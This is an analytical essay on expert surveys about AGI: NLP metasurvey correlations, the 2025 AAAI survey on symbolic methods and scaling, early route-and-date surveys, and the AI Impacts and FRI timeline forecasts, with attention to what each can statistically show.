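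One way to see why is to picture each statement as an arrow, with the correlation between two statements equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The AGI arrow is about 65 degrees from the understanding arrow (a correlation of +0.42), and the structure arrow is about 112 degrees from it (−0.38), but each may point in any direction at that angle. If the two tilt away from the understanding arrow in the same direction, the angle between them is 112 − 65 = 47 degrees, and their correlation is +0.68. If they tilt in opposite directions, the angle is 112 + 65 = 177 degrees, and the correlation is almost −1.

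The general formula for the range, with *r* and *s* as the two known correlations, is

r × s ± √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²)),

which gives −0.16 ± 0.84, or −1.00 to +0.68. The middle value, −0.16, is the correlation that would result if views on understanding were the only thing connecting the other two opinions. Nothing in the printed figures shows that they are.

Counting people gives a narrower range, because yes-or-no answers can't be arranged as freely as arrows, but it still leaves the direction open. Take 200 respondents, and let half of them think that a text-only model could understand language. The printed correlations and totals then determine how many people in each half hold the other two views. They don't determine how far these two views overlap:

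| Group | Think linguistic structure necessary | See progress toward AGI | Smallest possible number with both views | Largest possible number with both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who think a text-only model could understand | 31 | 78 | 9 | 31 |
| 100 who do not | 69 | 36 | 5 | 36 |
| All 200 | 100 | 114 | 14 | 67 |

The group in the top row has only 100 people, so the 31 and the 78 must overlap by at least 9 people and can overlap by at most 31. Adding the ranges for the two groups shows that between 14 and 67 of the 100 supporters of linguistic structure see progress toward AGI. If only 14 do, then all 100 of the others see progress, which would strongly support the common assumption. If 67 do, then only 47 of the others see progress, and supporters of structure are more optimistic about AGI than everyone else.

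The limit of 0.28 rules out most of this range. It implies that at least 43 of the 100 supporters of structure see progress toward AGI, and the table implies that at most 67 do. The printed results are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate difference in the expected direction to a somewhat smaller one in the opposite direction.

### Language-model optimists and pessimists

Michael and colleagues nevertheless suggest, based on the correlations, that there are distinct "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language model). Optimists believe that scaling could solve most NLP problems and might lead to AGI. Pessimists believe that the field gives scaling too much priority, that AGI is less likely, and that researchers should look for insights in linguistics, cognitive science and other fields.

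The description of the pessimists comes close to the common assumption about structure and AGI. But most of the evidence for that description comes from correlations with one statement, about whether text-only models could understand language. People who doubted that they could tended to favour linguistic structure and tended not to see progress toward AGI, but no printed correlation directly links those two opinions. "AGI is less likely" also goes beyond the survey, which had no question about how likely AGI was.

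The team also used principal component analysis, which identifies the main ways people's answers differ. It finds the weighted combination of answers that varies most between respondents, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The team coded the answers as numbers from −1 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree", in steps of 0.5, and added yes-or-no facts about each person's background, which made 101 numbers for each respondent.

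The first combination explains 11.7% of the variance, and the team named it "Scaling Maximalism". People score high on it if they think that text-only models (weight 0.36) and models trained on images and other data (0.29) could understand language. They also score high if they disagree that the carbon footprint of large models is a major concern (0.29), that the field focuses too much on scale (0.28), and that linguistic structure is necessary (0.26). Despite the name, the claim that scaling will be sufficient does not have one of the five largest weights. One likely reason is that most people rejected it, so the answers varied little.

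The second combination, which the team called "Concern about Fast Progress", explains 5.5% of the variance. Its strongest weights are on the statements that AGI should be a priority (0.48) and that recent developments are steps toward AGI (0.38). The next strongest are on the statements that it is unethical to release systems that are easy to misuse (0.28), that the carbon footprint is a major concern (0.26) and that AI could plausibly transform society (0.24).

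Only the carbon statement is among the five strongest weights of both combinations. Worrying about the carbon footprint lowers a researcher's score on "Scaling Maximalism" and raises it on "Concern about Fast Progress". Counting only the published weights, one person could have the lowest possible score on the first scale and the highest possible score on the second. This person would think that linguistic structure is necessary, that the field is obsessed with scale, that models don't understand language and never will, and that large models waste energy. They would also think that recent work is leading toward AGI, that this could transform society, that the field should make AGI a priority, and that nobody should release easily misused systems. The analysis doesn't show how many such people there are, but it does show that concern about AGI isn't found mainly among enthusiasts for scale.

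The method makes the two combinations uncorrelated, so their lack of correlation doesn't show that views about AGI and views about scale are independent. A single statement can contribute to both combinations, but the team printed only the five strongest weights for each. Seeing progress toward AGI probably has some weight in "Scaling Maximalism" too, though no more than 0.26, because it correlates at +0.42 with the statement that has the most weight there.

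The team's table lists two more combinations. "Deep Learning Pessimism" (5.2%) groups people who think that much research on explaining models is on the wrong track, that most NLP research is dubious and that an AI catastrophe is plausible. "Jaded Empiricism" (4.0%) is the only one of the four with a background fact, having published at least 21 papers, among its strongest weights. Neither combination has a statement about structure among its five strongest weights.

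All four combinations together explain about 26% of the variance, and explaining 80% takes 34. Michael and colleagues conclude from this that sorting NLP researchers into a few opposing camps, such as pro-scale and anti-scale, would miss a lot of disagreement within each camp. In the 2023 version, they describe all the correlations they measured as "weak to moderate" and warn that individuals "cannot be cleanly split" into optimists and pessimists. They think the combinations are probably not very useful for reasoning about what any particular person believes, since everyone is a mixture of all of them.

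## The 2025 AAAI survey on symbolic methods and the route to AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for all of AI, published a survey in March 2025 that came closer than the metasurvey to asking what AGI will require. About 62% of respondents to one question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. On another question, about 76% thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Journalists have treated these figures as one opinion held by the same majority, but the percentages alone don't justify that, and neither answer predicts when AGI will arrive.

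### Who answered which questions

AAAI ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then AAAI's president, chose a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI (2025) has 17 chapters on different topics, each with a summary of survey respondents' views.

The survey was open to the whole AAAI community and drew 475 respondents. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research lab, and about a fifth were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. Rossi's introduction doesn't give the number of people AAAI invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

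Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% (about 262 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, the study of systems with physical bodies. Percentages in different chapters can therefore describe different groups of respondents.

Of the people who answered the questions on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. Researchers who work on reasoning may well value symbolic methods more than others do, since formal logic and solvers have a long history in that field. In the chapter on embodied AI, AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection, but still calls it significant that about three quarters of those who answered think embodiment matters for future research. That is a fair conclusion about people interested in embodiment, but we can infer little from it about the 69% who didn't answer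 those questions. Self-selection also affects the reasoning results, though less, because more than half of respondents answered that section.

### How much symbolic technique human-level reasoning needs

Respondents estimated "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". The groups below come from three overlapping figures that AAAI gives. The head counts assume that all 262 people answered.

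| Share of symbolic techniques needed | Respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% | 100 |
| Half, or somewhat more | 37.0% | 97 |
| 75% or more | 24.8% | 65 |

The three groups add up to exactly 100%, so nobody gave an answer between 25% and 50%. Respondents apparently picked from a few fixed options, and the middle row consists of people who picked 50%.

The 61.8% majority for "at least half" therefore depends on that middle option, which people with no firm view also tend to choose. If the middle option is grouped with the lower answers instead, 75% of respondents thought that half or less would be enough. Both figures are accurate, but the first sounds like support for symbolic AI and the second like doubt about it. The 162 people who said at least half are also only about a third of the 475 who took part in the survey.

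It is unclear whether the percentage refers to a system's components, its computation or the steps in its reasoning. For example, a language model might hand every hard logical problem to a solver, a program that searches for an answer satisfying a set of formal constraints. Some respondents might call this system mostly neural because the network does nearly all the computing, while others might call it mostly symbolic because the solver does the important reasoning.

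Only 23.7% of respondents said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% of them thought that the techniques for human-level reasoning must be at least half symbolic, but didn't think that reasoning in general requires a solver. This suggests that many respondents understood "symbolic" loosely, or set a higher bar for human-level reasoning than for reasoning in general. Those who favored symbolic techniques didn't necessarily see formal logic as the basis of all reasoning.

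The question is also an imperfect stand-in for the claim that AGI needs structure designed by experts, because it is about reasoning and AGI might need other abilities, such as acting in the physical world. But symbolic techniques are usually designed by people, so the question is closer to that claim than the metasurvey's statement about linguistic structure.

An answer of "75%" doesn't imply a late date for AGI either, because respondents may think that many of the symbolic tools already exist. Solvers verify computer hardware and software. AAAI also describes language models that call calculators and formal planning systems, and an Amazon service that checks a model's output against formal rules.

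### Whether scaling will produce AGI

In the survey's questions about AGI, 76% of respondents said that scaling current approaches is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a thread of brief forum posts. Similarly, only 17% of respondents to the metasurvey agreed that scaling would be sufficient in NLP.

The survey question was about "current approaches", which include more than language models, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. A respondent might expect language models to fall short but another current method, such as learning by trial and error in simulated worlds, to succeed when scaled up. That person wouldn't be among the 76%, even though the headline matches their view.

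The distinction between scaling an approach and replacing it was also shifting while the panel worked. Companies had begun to release "reasoning models", language models that produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. AAAI treats research on them as one way to bring rigour back to machine reasoning, alongside systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Some respondents probably counted reasoning models as a current approach, and others as the kind of new idea that scaling needs.

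Researchers who doubt that scaling will be enough may disagree about what is missing. When the survey asked about factual accuracy and trustworthiness, the listed remedy most often rated important or very important was new neural network architectures (73% for accuracy and 77% for trustworthiness). For trustworthiness, 61% gave that rating to replacing neural networks with understandable models. These questions weren't about AGI, but the answers show strong demand for new methods that are still neural. The reasoning chapter also lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning will require breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

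So the 76% probably include people who want symbolic AI, people who want better neural networks and people who think nobody has had the decisive idea yet. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* goes further, reporting that "a panel of hundreds" thinks the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way. The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents. Someone who thinks AGI needs language models plus one more ingredient would say scaling isn't enough without thinking the field is on the wrong path.

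### How far the two majorities must overlap

Respondents to the AAAI survey answered two separate questions, one about scaling and AGI and the other about the ingredients of human-level reasoning. Jones combines the results in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, writing that AAAI's members said neural networks alone won't be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and that "instead" most said a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be needed. The word "instead" makes it sound as if the people who doubted neural networks alone gave the need for symbolic AI as their reason.

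If the same people answered both questions, at least 37.8% of them gave both answers (76 + 61.8 − 100), and at most 61.8% did. The overlap would be about 47% (76% of 61.8%) if the two opinions were unrelated.

An overlap of 38% or more may look like a link, but it only reflects the size of the majorities. When 76% of people doubt scaling, most members of almost any large group will doubt it. A link exists only if supporters of symbolic techniques doubt scaling more often than everyone else does:

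| Overlap | Doubt scaling, among those who said at least half symbolic | Doubt scaling, among the rest | Correlation of the yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible, 37.8% | 61% | 100% | −0.44 |
| No link, 47.0% | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Largest possible, 61.8% | 100% | 37% | +0.71 |

In the first row, supporters of symbolic techniques are the *less* sceptical group. This would happen if the people who saw little need for symbolic methods mostly wanted new neural architectures, while many who saw a great need counted hybrid systems among the current approaches. The two percentages are consistent with this result, though it's unlikely. A positive link between support for symbolic methods and scepticism seems more plausible, because someone who thinks human-level reasoning must be half symbolic has an obvious reason to doubt that scaling up today's mostly neural systems will achieve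 it.

The assumption that the same people answered both questions is also generous, because topics were optional. About 262 respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 162 of them supported symbolic techniques. If all 475 answered the question on scaling, 361 doubted scaling, and at least 361 + 162 − 475 = 48 people held both views, a tenth of the sample. At most 162 did, about a third. If fewer than about 410 people answered the scaling question, the minimum is zero, because all 162 supporters of symbolic techniques could have skipped it or answered differently. Most people who answered the scaling question could then doubt scaling, and most who answered the reasoning questions could want symbolic AI, without anyone holding both views.

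A cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each combination of answers, would settle this. AAAI's chapter on reasoning gives only totals for the symbolic estimates, without breaking them down by respondents' views on scaling. AAAI's staff prepared and ran the survey, so they could produce the table from the existing responses if they kept each person's answers together.

### Why doubt about scaling is not a late date

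Someone can think scaling is unlikely to produce AGI and still expect AGI soon by another route. Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 25% chance of producing AGI, by 2035 if at all, and thinks that if scaling falls short, a new method has a 40% chance of succeeding by 2035. This respondent would tick "unlikely" for scaling, yet their overall chance of AGI by 2035, about ten years after the survey, is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55.

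Writers often move from a claim about the route to AGI to a claim about its date without saying so. Goforth's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?* quotes a New York Times passage that puts the AAAI result just before the remark that claims of AGI's imminent arrival rest on extrapolation and wishful thinking. The result does weaken one argument for an early date, that current methods will reach AGI if existing trends continue, but it has no bearing on the hope that someone will soon find a better method.

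Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, and that current systems learn extremely slowly and making them larger won't change this. Bouchard connects this argument to a late timeline, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. That estimate depends on how long a fix would take to find, which the failure of scaling alone doesn't determine.

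In *Beyond big models*, on the website of her employer, IBM, Rossi calls for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger". This is advice about what to build, and a researcher could give it because they expect the integrated systems to work soon. Van der Weij also reports that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Like the metasurvey's statement on AGI as a priority, this result concerns respondents' priorities and does not measure when they expect AGI.

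The survey's questions about present systems did touch on timing. Around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factual accuracy or trustworthiness would soon be solved. A respondent who thinks AGI must be reliable might take this as a reason to expect it later, but "soon" has no fixed length, and others might call a system AGI even if it sometimes invents facts, as people do.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI asked 193 of its Fellows in March 2016 when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It sent the question on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who later sat on the 2025 panel, and 80 Fellows replied. This was the only question, so the poll couldn't show what kind of system they had in mind.

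## Surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked for both a route and a date

Between 2009 and 2013, researchers ran three surveys in which the same people said how they thought human-level AI would be built and when they expected it. The largest had 170 respondents. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports no relevant correlations between their answers on the two subjects, but gives no figures. The other two surveys had only 21 and 35 respondents, so only a strong link would have shown up.

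### Who answered

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009 for researchers working directly towards general intelligence. A magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), reports that eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. The others included heads of independent research organisations, corporate researchers and a software patent attorney. All but four did AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people who attend such a conference are probably highly selected for optimism about when AGI will arrive.

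Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled a machine intelligence conference in January 2011 and collected 35 questionnaires, from about 41% of participants. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from other fields, including neuroscience and literature. According to Müller and Bostrom, this group overlapped significantly with the one at AGI-09, so the two surveys are not independent.

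Müller and Bostrom invited four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 31% of the people they invited answered:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 2050 |
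| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

Anyone who belonged to two groups was counted once in each, so there may have been slightly fewer than 170 different people. Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers, and their dates were the earliest. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) also criticizes the sample because only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in AI.

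### The dates they gave

The three surveys used different targets. Baum and colleagues asked about four milestones: holding a conversation well enough to pass as a human (the Turing test), doing third-grade schoolwork, producing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about a machine that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom asked about one that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it would associate the questionnaire with one camp.

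| Survey | Target | Median year, 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Newer surveys have replaced these figures as forecasts, but only the differences between respondents matter for testing the link between route and date, and those were large. In 2011, the middle half of the answers for a 50% chance of AGI ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest answer was 3050.

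In the 2009 survey, each person's date also depended on the milestone, so there was no single date to compare with their preferred route. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other three milestones, but they disagreed about the order of those three. One thought Nobel-level science was easier than the Turing test because a machine taking the test has to "fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies".

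### The routes on offer

The AGI-09 questionnaire offered seven specific approaches and an integrative design combining several approaches. The specific ones were a large hand-coded knowledge base, logic that can handle uncertainty, probability theory, neural networks, evolutionary learning, nonlinear dynamical systems and mathematical theory. The hand-coded knowledge base is the clearest case of expert-designed structure, but a strong majority preferred the integrative design. Probability theory got the most strong support of the specific approaches, though none got it from more than a few people.

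An integrative design may or may not include hand-coded knowledge, so we can infer little about the majority's views on built-in structure from their answer. The comments on funding are more informative. Many respondents thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and one wrote that "AGI requires more theoretical study than real investment". Yet most of the group expected AGI fairly soon, like the invented respondent A in the earlier worked example, who thinks that AGI needs a design and that the design is almost ready. This is unsurprising, since many people at the conference were presumably working on their own designs.

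About the route, Sandberg and Bostrom asked only how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected a very close copy, such as a whole brain emulation (a detailed software model of a particular brain). Another 12 expected a system substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial one. This scale doesn't measure belief in expert-designed structure. An emulation contains much structure that no expert designed, and a completely artificial system could be either hand-written logical rules or a neural network trained from scratch.

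Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches "might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could tick as many of 17 options as they liked. They listed the named approaches alphabetically, without the groups used here:

| Kind of approach | Options, with the share of respondents who ticked each |
|---|---|
| Often designed by hand | Integrated cognitive architectures 42.0%, logic-based systems 21.3%, Bayesian nets 2.6% |
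| Learning, search and scale | Artificial neural networks 39.6%, faster computing hardware 37.3%, large-scale datasets 35.5%, evolutionary algorithms or systems 29.0% |
| Study of minds and brains | Cognitive science 47.9%, algorithms from computational neuroscience 42.0%, whole brain emulation 29.0% |
| Bodies and groups | Embodied systems 34.9%, swarm intelligence 13.6%, robotics 4.1% |
| Mathematical theory | Algorithmic complexity theory 20.7% |
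| Other | Methods currently completely unknown 32.5%, other methods known to at least one investigator 23.7%, no method will ever contribute 17.8% |

(An integrated cognitive architecture is a fixed overall design that joins components for abilities such as memory, perception and reasoning. The 2.6% for Bayesian nets, which are networks of probabilities linking different events, is probably a misprint, since it matches no whole number of people out of about 170.)

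The shares add up to 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five options. Someone who ticked logic-based systems may well have ticked neural networks and large datasets too. "Might contribute" is much weaker than "is necessary", so a tick for logic doesn't show that the person thought AI needed it. About a third of respondents ticked unknown methods. That answer is more interesting because it comes close to the second step in the argument from needed structure to a late date, which is that nobody yet knows how to build what is missing.

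Some respondents disliked the list of approaches. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one asked for a tick box for machine learning in general instead of neural networks specifically. Another wanted to indicate an overlay of logic, swarms and evolution, but did not tick integrated architectures because they seemed to be something else. A third would have preferred to lay out a research scenario, with the listed approaches and the major breakthroughs placed along a time axis, which would have tied the route directly to the date.

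One anonymous commenter favored general learning but had a late timeline. They believed that "only the field of automatic learning is promising" and thought it would take many decades and new, presently unknown methods to mature.

### The search for a link

Müller and Bostrom asked about approaches first, both to get respondents to think about what high-level machine intelligence would involve before naming a year and to see whether people who preferred particular approaches gave different dates. For example, they wanted to know whether those who thought embodied systems were crucial expected a longer wait. They reported in one sentence that they found no relevant correlations of this sort.

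They don't say how large a correlation had to be to count as relevant, or whether the correlations include people who answered "never". They left these answers out of the average dates, and if they also left them out of the correlations, the comparison excludes the most sceptical respondents.

The survey's figures suggest that there may have been a link too small to qualify. Whole brain emulation was the only approach on which the four groups differed significantly: 46% of the AGI group selected it, and none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group also gave the earliest dates. Across all the groups combined, respondents who selected emulation should therefore have given at least slightly earlier dates, unless the association ran the other way within the groups.

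The ticks may also have been a noisy measure of what people thought. About 30 respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", and they should also have answered "never" when asked for a date. But only 7 people ticked "never" for a 50% chance, so at least 23 of the 30 either gave a year or left the question blank. In the comments, Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complained that the list had no option for people who doubted that the aim would be achieved, so some doubters may have ticked the stronger statement instead. Noise of this kind pushes correlations towards zero.

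Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the correlations between all pairs of their variables. They probably tested brain-likeness against the dates, because they report 17 variables, and the questionnaire yields 17 if brain-likeness is included (three dates, six types of developer, five outcomes, brain-likeness, prior thought and the odds for Watson). This is not certain, because they also report 120 pairs, which would fit 16 variables. Three correlations were significant, and none linked the route to a date. The strongest, at 0.8, was between a late year for a 10% chance and the expectation that the consequences of AI would be neutral.

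Neither the article's abstract nor the magazine summary of the AGI-09 survey relates respondents' preferred approach to the date they expected AGI. The summary comes closest, reporting that a few respondents were very optimistic about robotics as the path to AGI in the relatively near term, while the rest thought robotics was probably unnecessary. So few respondents can't establish a pattern between approach and date.

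Outsiders can't easily make the comparison. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they would put the raw data online, but the results page on PT-AI, the website of Müller's conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, gives only totals and group figures. The site's index page for the poll, *ai polls*, doesn't list a data file either. Sandberg and Bostrom promised their respondents they would publish compiled statistics.

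The AGI-09 data is slightly more accessible. AI Impacts reproduces a chart of participants from the article and notes that another chart gives each person's range of dates in the same order. Anyone who also knew each participant's preferred approach could match approaches to dates by hand. Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (2010) offers the questionnaire for download but mentions no file of answers.

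### How weak a link these samples could reveal

In a small sample, chance can produce sizeable correlations. The threshold for significance is about 2/√*n* for *n* people, which gives 0.11 for the metasurvey's 327 respondents. For 21 people the formula gives 0.44 and the exact threshold is 0.43, so a smaller correlation can't be distinguished from no link.

A true correlation exactly at the threshold would still go unnoticed about half the time, because roughly half of all samples would come out below it. The last two columns of this table give the approximate chance that a random sample would produce a significant result if the true correlation were 0.28, which is the largest the metasurvey's printed results allow between structure and AGI, or 0.20:

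| Respondents | Smallest correlation distinguishable from zero | Rank variance explained at that point | Chance of detecting a true 0.28 | Chance of detecting a true 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.43 | 19% | 23% | 14% |
| 35 | 0.33 | 11% | 37% | 21% |
| 170 | 0.15 | 2% | 96% | 75% |

If the link is about as strong as the metasurvey results allow, surveys with 21 or 35 respondents would miss it more than half the time, so the lack of a reported link in them is no evidence against one. The survey of 170 would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.28 with a well-measured opinion.

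The thresholds in the table apply to a single comparison, and all three surveys allowed many. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that about six of 120 pairs would look significant by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 35 respondents, this raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.33 to about 0.56, or about 0.59 for the 32 who answered the question about the brain. They would therefore not have reported a correlation of 0.5 between route and date, though that would be remarkably strong for two opinions. The conference also included visiting groups whose members presumably shared views, so the 35 answers carried less information than 35 independent ones.

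Müller and Bostrom had 17 options and three dates for each respondent, or 51 pairs. If they applied the same correction, a correlation had to reach about 0.25, instead of 0.15, to be significant. In that case, their null result rules out little more than the metasurvey does, though their survey did ask for a year.

About 36 people in that survey ticked logic-based systems, the option most like the symbolic structure that Marcus defends. If one ranked all the respondents from the earliest date to the latest, a correlation of 0.15 between ticking this option and giving a later date would put these 36 at the 58th percentile on average and everyone else at the 48th. At 0.25, the averages would be about the 64th and the 46th.

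People who thought the whole subject confused were also less likely to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence" misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who had not responded, and only three replied. Two were from the most-cited group and expected such a machine earlier than was typical of that group. The third, from the 2011 conference group, expected it later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Three replies are too few to show whether the people who didn't respond were more sceptical.

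In a poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants chose the earliest date by which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, the median respondent at AGI-09 gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. The three surveys drew much of their samples from audiences like the one at AGI-09, so they included few people who expected AGI late. If researchers who think AI needs built-in structure do expect AGI later, most of them would be in that group.

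## Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive

The surveys from 2009 to 2013 that covered both how AGI will be built and when it will arrive were mostly too small to detect anything but a strong link between the two. Since 2016, much larger surveys have collected dates from thousands of AI researchers, but they include almost no questions about how those researchers think AGI will be built. In the largest series, the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. The dates in this series also depend heavily on the question. Two ways of asking produced answers 17 years apart, and two similar definitions produced answers 69 years apart. Both differences are larger than any the researchers report between groups of respondents.

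### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the four rounds so far. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the 2016 round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives results from the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

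| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The survey asks about two targets and doesn't use the term AGI. High-level machine intelligence is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is reached when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

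In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it invited everyone who had published at six venues, including the AAAI conference, and paid each respondent $50. For the 2024 round it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. To keep the questionnaire short, it gave most questions to only some respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable dates for high-level machine intelligence and 774 for full automation.

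The years in the table come from an average of all the forecasts, not from a typical respondent. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them to show how that person's probability rises over time. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A small group that is nearly certain AGI will come soon can therefore make the combined date earlier. People who answered "never" stayed in the calculation, with a date 100 million years away in the 2023 data. This improves on Müller and Bostrom, who left such answers out of their averages.

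### What the questionnaires ask about the route

Grace and colleagues report no questions about whether AI needs expert-designed structure or whether scaling current methods will be enough. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the earlier rounds have much the same gap.

The closest questions are about five inputs to AI progress over the previous decade: researchers' effort, the falling cost of computation, work on larger training datasets, funding, and better algorithms. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been with only half as much of one input. For computation, the question halved the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the cost had really fallen to a hundredth, respondents had to imagine that it had fallen only to a tenth.

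On average, respondents thought this change to the cost of computation would have reduced progress most, but they considered all five inputs substantial. Opinions on each input varied widely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that progress would have been unaffected or would have stopped.

These answers are weak evidence of respondents' views on inductive bias, even for people who understood the question. Marcus could agree that cheap computation drove the last decade of progress and still think AGI needs innate structure. "Progress in AI algorithms" includes both a better general learning method, which Sutton would welcome, and a new symbolic design, which he would expect to be overtaken, so someone on either side might rate algorithms highly.

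Grace and colleagues do not report whether people who credited computation gave different dates from people who credited algorithms. Others could check using the public anonymised answers, but the sample would be smaller than 1,714 because only some of the people who gave a date also answered the questions about inputs. The survey also asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. If the public file includes those answers, an analyst could compare dates between areas with and without a strong tradition of symbolic methods.

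Some of the 39 tasks in the survey also restrict what developers may build in or how much data the system may use. One is to beat professional testers at all Atari games "using no game-specific knowledge". Another is to sort lists much longer than any in the training data, without being given the form of the solution. A third is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. According to the questionnaire, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000.

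In 2023, respondents as a group gave each of these three tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone who thinks learning systems need a lot of built-in knowledge might give the Atari task a late date. But people who are generally optimistic about AI will give early dates for both the Atari task and high-level machine intelligence, so optimism alone could explain a correlation between the two dates. The Go task doesn't separate the two sides of the debate over built-in knowledge either, because it limits the number of games but lets developers build in whatever they like.

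### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people about AI over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their views with the general public's. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

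*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

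The panel's 2050 date is eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042, but it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who gives that assumption an 80% chance, and thinks 2050 is the halfway point if it holds, gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, so their year for a 50% chance is later. The panel gave a later date even though its target looks easier, since AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work. The two surveys asked different people different questions at different times, so the totals aren't enough to tell which difference is responsible.

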